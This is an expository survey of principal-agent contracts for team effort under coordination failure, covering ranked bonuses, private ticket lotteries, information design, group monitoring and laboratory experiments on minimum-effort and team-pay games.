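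The mall satisfies Chan's assumptions, with weights in the ratio 1:4:6. In games like this, where each pair's gains depend on how much a store values its neighbours and how much it matters to them, a store's weight is the first quantity divided by the second. Ranking by weight gives the same order as Bernstein and Winter's tournament, and cycles cannot occur. The number of neighbours a store affects does not change its rank, because a central store both gives and receives more. A landlord who expects the stores to maximize the potential should pay the same 17 as one who plans for the worst equilibrium.

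The result does not hold for the original team, where effort is hidden and the principal can pay only for success. Winter's bonuses just meet the earlier condition for "all work" to maximize the potential, because their reciprocals add up to 0.75. Four equal bonuses of 16/3 also meet it but cost 21.3 in total instead of 37.5. With hidden effort, the two beliefs therefore require different contracts, and much of the criticism about overpaying still applies.

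### What the principal has to know and control

The guarantee depends on the principal's estimate of what an agent can achieve alone, which may be hard to observe in a team that normally works together. If working alone adds 0.049 to the chance of success instead of 0.05, a bonus of 20 raises the first agent's expected pay by only 0.98, which is less than his cost of effort, and "all shirk" is an equilibrium again. Raising every bonus by 5% would cover this error but reduce the principal's profit from 18 to 16.5.

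A margin does not always help. Bond and Pande, in *Coordinating Development*, consider a government that wants people to invest but can base payments only on their incomes. At a certain level of total investment, a person earns the same income whether or not they invest. Bond and Pande show that even an arbitrarily small error about this level can prevent the government from guaranteeing high investment.

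The principal may also depend on someone she cannot pay. *Contracting against Non-contractible Outsider* (2025) studies this problem, which earlier work had largely assumed away. Suppose the fourth member of the team is an outside supplier who values success at 4. He gains 0.6 by working if the other three work, but loses 0.2 if only two do. The principal therefore has to put him last and guarantee the effort of the other three with bonuses of 20, 10 and 5. If he valued success at less than 2.5, no bonuses for the others could induce him to work.

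Finally, the agents must know one another's terms. The second agent works for 10 because he knows that the principal has promised someone else 20. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that divide-and-conquer offers can arise in equilibrium when offers are public, but not when offers are private if an agent who receives an unexpected offer assumes that the others' offers are unchanged.

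## Private offers, monitoring and messages that make the guarantee cheaper

Winter's contract guarantees that all four agents work, but it leaves the principal a profit of 18, compared with 40 if she could count on them to play the equilibrium she prefers. Halac and colleagues found that she can recover much of the difference by making the offers private and keeping the agents uncertain about their places in the ranking.

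### A ranking that nobody knows

In their scheme, the principal puts the four agents in a random order and separately draws a whole number from 0 to 9. Each agent gets a ticket showing his place in the order plus this number. If she draws 6, for example, the tickets are 7, 8, 9 and 10. Each agent knows how the draw works and sees his own ticket and bonus, but not his colleagues'.

Each bonus is just high enough to make an agent willing to work if colleagues with lower tickets work and colleagues with higher tickets shirk.

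| Ticket | Possible places in the order | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 20 |
| 2 | First or second | 13.3 |
| 3 | First to third | 8.6 |
| 4 to 10 | Any | 5.33 |
| 11 | Second to fourth | 4.3 |
| 12 | Third or fourth | 3.3 |
| 13 | Fourth | 2.5 |

An agent with ticket 1 works whatever the others do. An agent with ticket 2 thinks there is a probability of 1/2 that a colleague has ticket 1 and will therefore work. Even if nobody else works, his own effort adds 0.075 to the chance of success on average, so a bonus of 1/0.075 is enough. An agent with any ticket from 4 to 10 thinks that zero, one, two or three colleagues are equally likely to have lower tickets. If they all work, his effort adds 0.1875 on average, and he needs a bonus of 1/0.1875 = 16/3, or about 5.33. Going up the tickets one at a time, we find that everyone works. (As with Winter's contract, each bonus must be slightly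 higher to make the preference strict.)

With ten possible draws, the bonuses add up to 24.4 on average and the principal's expected profit is 28.5. With a hundred possible draws, 97% of the offers are 5.33 and the expected profit is 30.7. As the number of possible draws grows, the average total of the bonuses approaches 21.3 and the expected profit approaches 0.80 × (60 − 21.3), or about 30.9. With only one possible draw, each holder can tell their place from their ticket, and the scheme is the same as Winter's contract.

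Four public offers of 5.33 would not guarantee that anyone works, because "all shirk" would still be an equilibrium. The private offers succeed because no agent can rule out a chain of lower tickets that leads back to an agent who is certain to work.

### Why equal pay returns

Halac and colleagues' general formula for the bonus is

bᵢ = cᵢ / Σᵣ μᵢᵣ · [p(r) − p(r − 1)],

where cᵢ is agent i's cost of effort and μᵢᵣ is the probability he assigns to being in place r. With a cost of 1 and a probability of 1/4 for each place, the formula gives 16/3, as above.

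The denominator is the agent's expected contribution if only those ahead of him work. One agent fills each place, so the four expected contributions add up to 0.75. If the principal raises one agent's expected contribution from 0.1875 to 0.2375, his bonus falls by 1.12. But another agent's must then fall to 0.1375, which raises his bonus by 1.94. Equal pay is therefore strictly cheapest for identical agents, whereas public offers require unequal pay. For the same reason, the principal does best if the tickets reveal as little as possible about the agents' places.

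Secrecy lowers the agents' total expected payoff from 26 under Winter's contract to about 13 under the lottery. The agents in first and second place lose, the third gains slightly, and the fourth gains a lot.

A bonus of 16/3 is also the threshold at which "all work" maximizes the potential. *On the Joint Design of Information and Transfers* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2022) shows that the cheapest private scheme always costs the same as the cheapest bonuses for which "all work" has the highest potential, even if the agents contribute differently to the project. A principal who can keep offers private can therefore guarantee effort for the same amount she would pay with public offers if she trusted the agents to maximize the potential.

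In the team with costs of 0.4, 1.5, 1.9 and 5, the best private bonuses are proportional to the square roots of the costs. They are 4.6, 8.9, 10.1 and 16.3, a total of 39.9 instead of 45, and the profit rises from 12 to 16.1. Agents with higher costs now always get higher bonuses, whereas under the public contract agent 3 gets less than agent 2 although his effort costs more. Agents with lower costs still earn more relative to their costs. If the costs differed enough, the principal would do better to tell the agents with the highest costs that they came last.

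### Trust, secrecy and long chains of reasoning

The lottery works only if the agents trust the principal to run it honestly, and she would gain by cheating. With a hundred possible draws, she could secretly give all four agents ticket 103 and a bonus of 2.5. Each would conclude that his colleagues had lower tickets and would work, and her profit would rise from 30.7 to 40. Halac and colleagues assume that the principal can commit to the draw. In practice, she might need an outsider to run it.

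The agents must also be unable to show each other their offers. If four agents with bonuses of 5.33 compared them, they might all shirk, as they might with public offers, and the principal would get only 1.9. Halac and colleagues prove that when agents can verifiably disclose their offers, there is an equilibrium in which they all do, because an agent who stayed silent would make his colleagues assume the worst about his ticket. The principal then earns no more than she could with public contracts. This gives firms a reason to forbid employees to discuss pay, which many American employers do.

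Finally, the agents must reason through many steps. An agent with ticket 103 works because he trusts a chain of 102 earlier deductions. The principal can shorten the chain at a moderate cost. With four possible draws, the chain has at most seven steps and her expected profit is still 24.9.

Halac and colleagues also show that the principal could get arbitrarily close to 40 if an agent's bonus could depend on the others' offers. Suppose each agent independently has a 10% chance of a firm offer of 20, and an agent without one gets a bonus only if all three colleagues have firm offers. He can then ignore the risk that a colleague shirks, because he gets nothing in those cases anyway. His chance of being eligible for the bonus is one in a thousand, so it has to be 2,500 to make him work. The principal's expected profit is 34.4. With a 1% chance of a firm offer, the expected profit rises to 39.4,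 but the bonus is 2.5 million for a project worth 60. No principal could credibly promise this, and a risk-averse agent would value it far below its average.

### Changing information without changing pay

A principal who cannot change the payoffs may still influence what players know about them. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2024), in *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, study a designer who wants players to take the higher action but expects them to play the smallest equilibrium.

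In their main example, two players decide whether to invest. Investing costs 7 for player 1 and 8 for player 2. Each investor gains 3 if the other invests too and 9 if the state of the economy is good, which has probability 1/2. The designer knows the state, decides in advance what to tell the players in each case, and wants as many of them as possible to invest.

| What the designer can do | Expected number who invest |
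|---|---|
| Give private advice and choose the equilibrium | 1.9 |
| Send private signals, with the smallest equilibrium | Almost 1.5 |
| Send public signals, with the smallest equilibrium | 1.29 |
| Reveal the state | 1 |

If she can choose the equilibrium, she always advises player 1 to invest. She advises player 2 to invest whenever the state is good and 80% of the time when it is bad. Following this advice is an equilibrium, but so is never investing.

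To get almost 1.5, the designer encourages both players whenever the state is good and nearly half the time when it is bad. When they are encouraged, the state is good with probability about 2/3. Player 1 then expects to lose 1 by investing alone and to gain 2 by joining player 2. Player 2 expects to lose 2 by investing alone and to gain 1 by joining player 1. If the designer made the encouragement public, neither player would invest under the smallest equilibrium.

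The designer therefore gives each player a private numbered ticket, and player 1's number is the lower one two times out of three. If each player expects the other to invest only when the other's ticket is lower, player 1's expected gain from investing is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 2 = 0, and player 2's is 1/3 × (−2) + 2/3 × 1 = 0. Encouraging them slightly less often in the bad state makes both gains positive. To start the chain, the designer makes it almost certain that the state is good when a player gets ticket 1, so that player invests whatever the other does.

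Morris and colleagues call this condition sequential obedience. It requires a random order in which each player is willing to take the higher action even if only those before him do. Winter's ranking is the special case in which the order is fixed and known. Morris and colleagues prove that any outcome the designer can bring about in the smallest equilibrium must satisfy the condition. With a few technical additions, the condition is also sufficient.

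They also find that the designer's best plan in such games is often to have either everyone act or nobody act. This holds if the game has a potential, the players are not too different, and the designer does not value partial participation too highly. She should then encourage everyone to act in as many cases as possible, as long as the potential, averaged over those cases, is at least as high when everyone acts as when nobody does.

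As with private bonuses, the gain disappears if the players share what they know. If the designer expects them to share information in the way that is worst for her, she can do no better than with a public signal, which yields 1.29 in the example.

Timing can substitute for secrecy. *Informational Puts* (2024) shows that if a designer can achieve an outcome in one equilibrium, she can make it the only equilibrium outcome by releasing information over time. Her signals are inconclusive, which keeps agents who turn pessimistic from becoming too pessimistic. The policy also remains optimal at every later date, so she is never tempted to abandon it, unlike the principal in the ticket lottery, who is tempted to cheat as soon as the agents believe her.

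### Judging smaller groups

The principal could also reduce the agents' doubts about one another by making each agent's pay depend on fewer colleagues. In *Monitoring Teams*, Halac, Kremer and Winter (2021) study a principal who can divide agents into groups and check whether each group has completed all its tasks.

The team of four fits this model exactly. Suppose each agent has his own task, and the project succeeds if all four tasks are completed. Each agent completes his task with a probability of about 0.95 if he works and half that if he shirks, so the chances of success are the same as before. The principal ranks the agents publicly within each group and pays them if their group completes its tasks.

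| Groups | Expected cost of guaranteed effort | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| All four together | 30 | 18 |
| Three and one | 16 | 32 |
| Two pairs | 12 | 36 |
| Four individuals | 8 | 40 |

If the principal could count on her preferred equilibrium, the expected cost would be 8 in every row and monitoring would be worthless. If she needs a guarantee, being able to judge two pairs separately is worth 18 to her, but being able to judge each agent individually is worth only another 4. Equal groups are best because each additional member doubles the bonus that the first agent needs in order to work alone.

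When agents' effort costs differ, the principal should put those with the lowest costs in different groups, so that each reassures a colleague whose cost is higher. For example, if she divides four agents with costs of 0.4, 1.5, 1.9 and 5 into two pairs, her profit is 26.6 if she separates the two with the lowest costs and 25.8 if she pairs them.

Two public pairs earn her more than the private lottery, and they don't require secrecy or more than two steps of reasoning. But she has to be able to verify each pair's results separately. Halac, Kremer and Winter give the example of a hiring team. The firm can judge the quality of the applicants interviewed and the quality of those hired, but it cannot combine the tasks in any way it likes.

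In *Monitoring Team Members*, Camboni and Porcellacchia (2025) consider a firm that sees both the team's result and a separate signal about each worker. Suppose the principal of the four-agent team also gets a report on each agent that is always good if he works and good half the time if he shirks. If she trusted the agents to work together, she would pay each one only when his report was good and the project succeeded. This uses all the available information and costs her 1.33 per agent on average.

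An agent who doubts his colleagues would need a much larger bonus of this kind. If the principal ranked all four agents and paid them this way, the guarantee would cost 20. Paying an agent for a good report alone costs 2, whatever he believes about his colleagues. Her cheapest guarantee pays three agents for good reports alone and the fourth only if his report is good and the project succeeds. It costs 7.33 and leaves her a profit of 40.7. She deliberately doesn't base the first three agents' pay on the project's success, although it is informative about them, because their incentives would then depend on whether they trusted their colleagues.

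Camboni and Porcellacchia also let workers choose in advance how visible their effort is. More precise reports reduce what a worker earns from the firm's ignorance, but they can also move him up the ranking and increase his compensation for uncertainty about colleagues. Each worker therefore has a reason to be slightly more visible than the others. They compete until the extra compensation is gone, and everyone's payoff is the same as if the firm could choose its favourite equilibrium. The result depends on workers not colluding, since they would earn more if they all agreed to stay hard to monitor.

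Colleagues may be able to monitor each other. In Park and Song (2025), *Non-monitoring Monitoring in Teams*, the principal promises large bonuses for reporting a free rider, payable only if the team succeeds. An agent who expects a colleague to shirk then prefers to work and watch him. Because agents expect this, nobody shirks and nobody needs to watch.

### A choice that reveals an agent's plans

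*Costless Coordination through Public Contracting* (Yuan, 2026) uses neither secret offers nor additional monitoring. Before the work starts, all the agents except one publicly choose between "collaborate" and "monopolize". If they all choose "collaborate", everyone gets a modest bonus for success. Otherwise, the highest-ranked agent who chose "monopolize" gets a large bonus for success and everyone else gets nothing.

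For the team of four, the principal could set the shared bonus at 3 and the monopoly bonus at 23. An agent who makes this choice can compare three plans:

| Plan | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Collaborate, then shirk | At most 0.40 × 3 = 1.2 |
| Monopolize, then work alone | 0.10 × 23 − 1 = 1.3 |
| Collaborate, then work with everyone else | 0.80 × 3 − 1 = 1.4 |

An agent who intends to shirk should monopolize rather than collaborate, so if he chooses "collaborate", his colleagues can infer that he intends to work. Once all three have chosen "collaborate", the fourth agent expects them to work and works too. Each of the three can predict this, so he prefers collaborating to monopolizing. The principal's profit is 38.4, and it approaches 40 as the shared bonus approaches 2.5. Everyone gets equal pay and knows the terms before starting work.

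This also answers Aumann's objection that an agent who planned to shirk would promise to work anyway, because here an agent who makes that promise gives up the monopoly bonus.

The argument relies on repeatedly deleting weakly dominated plans. Deleting only strongly dominated plans is not enough, because an agent's choice makes no difference when a higher-ranked colleague monopolizes. Yuan proves that full effort is the only outcome left, regardless of the order of deletion, and that no mechanism can achieve this with bonuses that total 10 or less.

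The agents therefore have to treat a colleague's choice as the first step of a sensible plan and expect colleagues to interpret their own choices the same way. If they infer nothing about later effort from "collaborate", there is a bad equilibrium in which everyone expects shirking after "collaborate", so the highest-ranked agent monopolizes and the principal gets 0.10 × (60 − 23) = 3.7. This equilibrium is subgame perfect, meaning that nobody relies on a threat or promise he would not want to carry out. Yuan's mechanism thus gives a weaker guarantee than Winter's contract or the private lottery, which leave no bad Nash equilibrium.

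The principal also has to estimate the value of monopolizing very accurately. In the example, this value must lie between 1.2 and 1.4, so the true chance of success with one worker must be between about 0.096 and 0.104. If that chance were 0.11, an agent would prefer to monopolize even if he trusted everyone else to work. Higher shared bonuses allow more room for error but reduce the profit.

She must also be ready to enforce the monopoly contract. Once an agent has chosen it, everyone could gain by going back to the shared bonuses and working together. If the agents expected her to allow this, choosing "collaborate" would no longer show that an agent had given anything up.

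### When the principal cannot pay everyone involved

All these schemes assume that the principal can reward everyone whose action matters. In *Contracting against Non-contractible Outsider*, Li shows that having no contract with one of the parties can create several equilibria even when actions are substitutes.

Suppose a government wants a domestic firm to expand. Expansion costs the firm 6 if a foreign rival stays in the market and 2 if the rival leaves. The rival leaves if it expects the firm to expand and stays otherwise. A public subsidy of 2 makes "expand and leave" an equilibrium, but "don't expand and stay" is also an equilibrium unless the subsidy is at least 6. The firm's choice reinforces itself because expansion drives out the rival, which makes expansion more attractive. If the government could also pay the rival, substitution between the firms would not cause this problem.

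Secrecy can help here too, but for a different reason than in the ticket lottery. Suppose expansion is worth 7 to the government, and the rival knows this but cannot see the subsidy. If the rival stayed, the government would be willing to pay the firm 6 to expand. The rival therefore expects expansion and leaves, and a subsidy of 2 is then enough to make the firm expand. The government gains 5, compared with 1 if it publicly guarantees expansion with a subsidy of 6.

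This works only because expansion is worth more than 6 to the government. If it were worth 5, the government would not pay for expansion while the rival stayed, and "don't expand and stay" would also be an equilibrium under secrecy. Li finds more generally that a principal who worries about bad equilibria may prefer a private contract, but one who can choose the equilibrium never does.

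## Laboratory experiments on coordination and team pay

How much a principal should pay to rule out a bad equilibrium depends on how often people settle on one. Laboratory experiments provide some evidence of this, because the experimenter sets the payoffs and so knows every equilibrium before anyone plays.

### The minimum-effort game

The best-known experiment is the one that van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Undergraduates at Texas A&M University chose efforts from 1 to 7 at the same time, without talking. In each round, a participant earned, in dollars,

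0.60 + 0.20 · (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 · (own effort).

This is the minimum-effort game described earlier, with more players and seven effort levels. It is supermodular because a player who adds a unit of effort gains 0.10 if everyone else is already working harder than he is, and loses 0.10 otherwise. As before, every common effort level is an equilibrium, so Theorem 5 excludes nothing. The largest equilibrium pays each player 1.30 and the smallest pays 0.70.

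Theories of equilibrium selection make sharper predictions. Pareto dominance selects effort 7 in groups of any size. The potential is 0.20 times the lowest effort minus 0.10 times the sum of all efforts. If n players all choose effort e, it equals

0.10 · (2 − n) · e.

With three or more players, the potential is highest when everyone chooses effort 1. With two, it is zero whenever both players choose the same effort, so it does not select one common effort level over another.

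The groups of 14 to 16 played under these payoffs for ten rounds. Some then played with free effort, then with the original payoffs again, and finally in pairs. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, summarizes what happened:

| Group | Cost of a unit of effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 players | 0.10 | 72% chose effort 1 by round 10 |
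| The same players | 0 | 96% chose effort 7 by round 5 |
| The same players | 0.10 | 84% chose effort 1 by round 5 |
| Fixed pairs | 0.10 | 90% chose effort 7 within seven rounds |
| Pairs that changed every round | 0.10 | No clear trend |

The large groups started with widely varying efforts, but by round 10 the lowest effort was 1 in all seven sessions. The players probably understood the payoffs, because when effort was free and effort 7 weakly dominated every other choice, 84% of them chose it immediately. Crawford concludes that the large groups failed because their members were unsure what the others would choose.

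A player who raises his effort from 1 to 2 gains 0.10 if everyone else chooses at least 2 and loses 0.10 otherwise, so he needs to think it at least 50% likely that all the others will. With a single partner, he needs to be 50% sure of that partner, but in a group of 15 whose members choose independently, he needs to be about 95% sure of each of the others.

Pareto dominance therefore fails in large groups, as the potential predicts. The lack of a trend in changing pairs also fits the potential, which favors no effort level there. But the potential cannot explain why fixed pairs did so well. Only a player who will meet the same partner again has a reason to choose a high effort now to persuade that partner to do the same later.

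Output in this game depends entirely on the least cooperative member. Van Huyck and colleagues also ran games in which players, usually in groups of nine, earned the most by staying close to the group's median effort. Every common effort level was again an equilibrium, and everyone did best when all chose 7. With three minor exceptions, each group converged to the median effort of its first round.

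Occasional low effort lowers the minimum much more often than the median. If each player has a 5% chance of choosing low effort, by mistake or out of doubt, the chance that at least one player in a group of 15 does so and lowers the minimum is 54%. The median of nine players falls only if at least five choose low effort, which would almost never happen. The team of four with bonuses for success lies between these cases, since a single shirker halves the chance of success but doesn't make his colleagues' effort worthless.

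Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, report that several later experiments with large groups found similar failures. They also cite a study by Weber, Camerer and Knez in which groups of three coordinated well. This result counts against potential maximization, which selects the lowest effort in groups of three if the payoffs are like those above.

### Raising the bonus after a failure

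Brandts and Cooper asked whether a principal can rescue a group that is already in a bad equilibrium. In their experiment, four "employees" of a "firm" chose how many hours out of 40 to work hard, in steps of ten. An employee who chose E hours earned

200 − 5E + B · (lowest hours in the firm),

where B is the bonus rate. The firm earned 100 plus 60 − 4B for each hour of the lowest effort. Five hundred of these units were worth one dollar or one euro.

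Students in Barcelona and Cleveland played 30 rounds in fixed groups of four and saw all four choices after each round. The bonus rate was 6 for the first ten rounds. The experimenters then raised it to 8, 10 or 14 in most groups and left it at 6 in a control condition. The students did not know the later rates in advance.

At each of these rates, every common effort is an equilibrium, so the smallest equilibrium is 0 hours and the largest is 40. Theorem 6 implies that neither can fall when the bonus rises. Here both stay the same, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a higher bonus to change anything. Under best-response dynamics, a group where everyone has chosen 0 also stays there, because 0 is still the best response to 0.

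The first ten rounds produced the intended coordination failure. Average effort fell from 20.9 hours to 8.3, and in 45 of 58 firms the lowest effort in round 10 was zero. The experimenters then raised the bonus in 38 of these 45 firms. By round 20, all four employees were choosing 40 hours in 15 of the 38 firms, while the lowest effort was still zero in 11. In the control condition, announcing the same bonus again raised average effort for a few rounds, but the lowest effort stayed flat.

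Raising the bonus therefore helped, but raising it by more did not help more. Among the firms that had been at zero, 7 of 24 reached full effort with a bonus of 14, compared with 8 of 14 with a bonus of 8 or 10. Brandts and Cooper reached the same conclusion in the 2006 published version.

The next table compares firms whose bonus stayed at the new rate until the end. The first row gives average effort for all firms in round 10, and the other rows give averages for rounds 21 to 30. The second column shows how sure an employee must be that each colleague will work 10 hours before moving from 0 to 10, assuming colleagues choose independently.

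| Bonus rate | Confidence needed in each colleague | Average lowest effort | Firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 94% | 5.9 | 311 |
| 8 | 85% | 28.6 | 901 |
| 10 | 79% | 36.5 | 830 |
| 14 | 71% | 22.8 | 191 |

(Brandts and Cooper give 76% for a bonus of 14, but their payoffs imply 71%.) Each of the last three rows covers only nine or ten firms, so the differences in effort among them may be partly luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the differences in profit. A bonus of 14 leaves the firm 4 per hour of the lowest effort, so its profit could not exceed 260 even if everyone worked all 40 hours. The firm earned less on average at that rate than it had during the failure.

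These results are also evidence against using potential maximization to predict behavior in small groups that stay together. When all four employees choose E hours, the potential is (B − 20) · E, which is largest at zero effort for any bonus B below 20. The firm cannot profitably pay 15 or more, so a principal who relied on potential maximization would have seen no point in raising the bonus. Yet in 22 of the 48 firms that got a higher bonus, everyone worked 40 hours by round 20.

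Brandts and Cooper think the increase worked mainly as a signal. Each employee already knew that everyone would gain if they all worked harder, but not when the others would try. The announcement gave them a common moment to start. Nearly everyone raised their effort in round 11, though often only slightly. What happened next depended on how many employees had raised their effort by at least 20 hours:

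| Employees who raised effort by 20 hours or more | Firms | Average lowest effort in round 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 15.6 |
| 2 | 15 | 20.7 |
| 3 | 9 | 28.9 |
| 4 | 5 | 30.0 |

The pattern is plausible but narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5% level. The lowest effort in round 11 did not predict success, so success seems to have depended more on having a few bold employees than on having no cautious ones.

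The bold employees could lead only because their colleagues saw their effort. In related experiments, Brandts and Cooper showed employees only the lowest effort in their group. Coordination failures were about as common at first, but a higher bonus was much less likely to end them. A principal who cannot observe individual effort may still gain by letting the agents observe each other.

Brandts and Cooper tried three models of imperfect reasoning and learning, but none reproduced the strong response to the bonus. Even in a model where some players look ahead, simulated employees who didn't react at first kept their efforts low and brought the firm back to low effort. In the experiment, employees who reacted slowly often followed their colleagues a round or two later.

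### Taking the bonus away again

In some firms, the experimenters cut the bonus rate after ten rounds at 14. Full effort is still an equilibrium after the cut, so a group that had reached it would stay there if its members played best responses. When the rate fell to 10, average minimum effort rose. When it returned to 6, effort dropped sharply but stayed above its level in the first ten rounds.

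Ten firms went back to 6, and eight of them had a minimum above zero just before the cut. In two of the eight, everyone continued to work 40 hours. In the other six, at least one employee immediately worked less than the old minimum. Two of these six firms recovered because the remaining employees kept their efforts high. In the other four, at least one of the remaining employees also cut his effort, and the firm settled at a lower level.

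Van Huyck and colleagues' large groups had no such resilience. Almost everyone chose effort 7 when effort was free, but most chose 1 within five rounds once it was costly again. Players needed almost the same confidence in each of the others in both experiments, about 95% in the large groups and 94% in the firms at a bonus of 6. But the large groups had many more members who could lower the minimum effort, and members usually saw only that minimum. Because the experiments differ in both respects, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered more.

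A temporary bonus is attractive to a principal because a firm with full effort earns 1,540 per round at a bonus rate of 6, compared with 260 at 14. But the small number of firms makes it hard to say how often the improvement would last.

### Managers who can talk

*Overcoming Coordination Failure in Firms and Organizations* (Brandts 2009) describes a further experiment in which a participant played the manager. The four employees again spent ten rounds at a bonus of 6, and by the end of those rounds the lowest effort was zero in 77 of 86 firms. The manager then set the bonus in each of the remaining 20 rounds. In some firms the manager could also send messages to the employees, and in others the employees could write back. The employees could not write to one another, and they saw only the lowest effort in the firm.

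Firms with more channels of communication reached higher effort levels. The managers' choice of bonus seemed to matter less. Among the firms that could communicate and had started from zero, those with above-median profits paid an average bonus of 8.92 in the first five rounds under the new manager, compared with 8.72 for the others. The more successful managers sent twice as many relevant messages as the others.

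Brandts also estimated how much a manager's profit in a round changed with the bonus and with particular kinds of message:

| Change | Effect on profit, all rounds | Effect on profit when the last minimum was zero |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the bonus by 1 | −22 | +8 |
| Asking for more effort | +104 | +39 |
| Drawing attention to the bonus | +106 | +35 |
| Explaining the benefits of high effort | +59 | +5 |
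| Laying out a long-term plan | −49 | +51 |
| *Average profit, for comparison* | *315* | *140* |

The experimenters decided which firms could communicate, so the benefit of being able to talk is well established. The estimated effects of particular messages are less reliable because managers chose their own words. A manager who asks clearly for 40 hours may also manage better in other ways, and managers may write some messages in response to how the firm is already doing.

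A simple request gives all four employees the same target at the same time, much as the announcement of a higher bonus did. It does this even though, by Aumann's argument about promises, it should convey no information, since a manager always profits from more effort. The most successful approach was to name a specific effort level and point out that everyone would gain. Employees had to believe they were well paid, but a manager could often convince them by talking about the bonus instead of increasing it.

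### Winter's unequal bonuses

All these experiments offered the members of a group equal pay. Goerg, Kube and Zultan (2009), in *Treating Equals Unequally*, tested Winter's claim that a principal should pay identical agents unequally if their efforts are complements. Three participants decided whether to work, at a cost of 90 units each. Eighty units were worth one euro. The project's output depended on how many of them worked:

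| Technology | Nobody works | One works | Two work | All work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 20 | 40 | 65 | 100 |
| Substitutes | 20 | 55 | 80 | 100 |

With equal pay, each of the three agents got 4 per unit of output. With unequal pay, they got 3, 4 and 5, so both schemes cost the principal 12 per unit. The agents' choices fully determined output, which removed any effect of attitudes to risk.

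Under complements, an agent needs at least 4.5 per unit to work alone, 3.6 to join one colleague and about 2.6 to join two. The agent paid 5 therefore works whatever the others do, the agent paid 4 joins him, and the agent paid 3 joins them both. If all three are paid 4, everyone working and everyone shirking are both equilibria. Under substitutes, the three thresholds are reversed. With unequal pay, the agents paid 5 and 4 should then work and the agent paid 3 should shirk.

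Each group played six rounds. There were 12 groups in each condition with unequal pay and 11 in the one with equal pay.

| Technology and pay | Predicted share who work | Observed share |
|---|---|---|
| Complements, unequal pay | 100% | 91.7% |
| Complements, equal pay | 100% or 0% | 72.2% |
| Substitutes, unequal pay | 67% | 65.3% |

The lowest-paid agents account for most of the difference in effort between the technologies. They worked 89% of the time under complements and 22% under substitutes. The difference in overall effort rates is statistically significant (p = 0.0004).

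The evidence that unequal pay does better than equal pay is weaker. The difference over all six rounds has a p-value of 0.065, and the difference in the first round is not significant. But the participants' stated beliefs support Winter's explanation that the best-paid agent reassures the others. Under unequal pay, 83% expected both colleagues to work, compared with 62% under equal pay.

Resentment could easily have ruined the unequal scheme. When all work, the lowest-paid agent earns 210 and his colleagues earn 310 and 410. If he alone shirked, he would earn 195, only 15 less, while his colleagues would earn 170 and 235. He would prefer to shirk if each unit he earned less than a colleague bothered him as much as losing 0.06 units of his own pay. Some participants seem to have anticipated this. In the first round, 42% of the better-paid agents expected the lowest-paid one to shirk, but most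 of them were wrong.

Potential maximization predicts too much effort here. With equal pay of 4, the potential is 80, 70, 80 or 130 when zero, one, two or three agents work, so the theory selects "all work", but only 3 of 11 groups achieved full effort in every round. In the weak-link firms, it predicted too little effort. It is therefore a doubtful predictor of what a particular small team will do, although it may still rank contracts sensibly.

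Goerg and colleagues found support for Winter's contract when efforts are complements. They did not test equal pay when efforts are substitutes, so their results do not show how much a principal would lose by using unequal pay in that case.

### When a higher bonus can reduce effort

*Can Higher Bonuses Lead to Less Effort?* is the title of a 2011 working paper by Klor, Kube, Winter and Zultan. In theory, higher bonuses can reduce effort if agents act in turn, even when the agents are rational and feel no resentment.

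Suppose a project with two agents succeeds with probability 0.1, 0.3 or 0.6 when zero, one or two of them work. Effort costs 1, and agent 2 chooses after seeing whether agent 1 worked. Agent 1's bonus is 3.

If agent 2's bonus is 4, he copies agent 1. His effort is worth 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 to him if agent 1 has worked, but only 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 if agent 1 has not. Agent 1 can therefore raise the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.6 by working. This is worth 1.5 to him, so both work.

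If the principal raises agent 2's bonus to 6, agent 2 works whatever agent 1 does, because his effort is worth at least 1.2 to him. Agent 1's effort now raises the chance of success only from 0.3 to 0.6. This is worth 0.9 to agent 1, less than his effort costs him, so he shirks and the chance of success falls by half, to 0.3.

By Theorem 6, this cannot happen when the agents choose simultaneously. In that case, nobody would work at the lower bonus and agent 2 would work at the higher one. To predict the effect of a raise, a principal therefore needs to know both whether efforts are complements and who can see whose effort.

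### Do supermodular rules help people learn?

By Theorem 8, adaptive players in a supermodular game with one equilibrium eventually reach it. Chen and Gazzale tested whether supermodularity affects how real players behave in *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria?* (2004). In their game, player 1's production harms player 2. Player 1 names the compensation player 2 will receive per unit, and player 2 names the price player 1 will pay per unit. Player 1 then decides how much to produce.

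Both players lose money if their prices differ. Player 2's penalty is β times the squared difference, and the experimenters varied β. With the experiment's parameters, both players name a price of 16 in equilibrium whatever β is, and player 1 produces the efficient amount. The game is supermodular if β is at least 20.

Player 1's best price always equals player 2's. If player 1 names p, the best price for player 2 is

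[960 + (β − 20) · p] / (40 + β).

| β | Player 2's best price as player 1's rises from 0 to 40 |
|---|---|
| 0 | Falls from 24 to 4 |
| 18 | Falls from 16.6 to 15.2 |
| 20 | Always 16 |
| 40 | Rises from 12 to 22 |

Each session had 12 participants, who changed partners every round for 60 rounds. Play converged significantly better in the supermodular versions, and in the version with β at 18, than when β was 0. Raising β from 18 to 20, or from 20 to 40, did not significantly improve convergence. Most of these results persisted when Chen and Gazzale simulated longer play with a learning model.

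The table suggests why 18 worked about as well as 20. At 18, player 2 should name 15, 16 or 17 whatever player 1 does, so she hardly needs to predict player 1's choice. At exactly 20, naming 16 is a dominant strategy. The experiment therefore cannot fully separate the benefit of complementarity from that of an almost obvious best choice. The results fit Mathevet's advice to designers not to go far beyond the threshold.

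Other experiments support the idea that people learn stable equilibria more easily. Healy's *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design* compares five ways of funding a public good when participants know only their own preferences. The participants appeared to choose best responses to what they had recently observed. Among the mechanisms with efficient equilibria, those that are globally stable under such behaviour were the most efficient.

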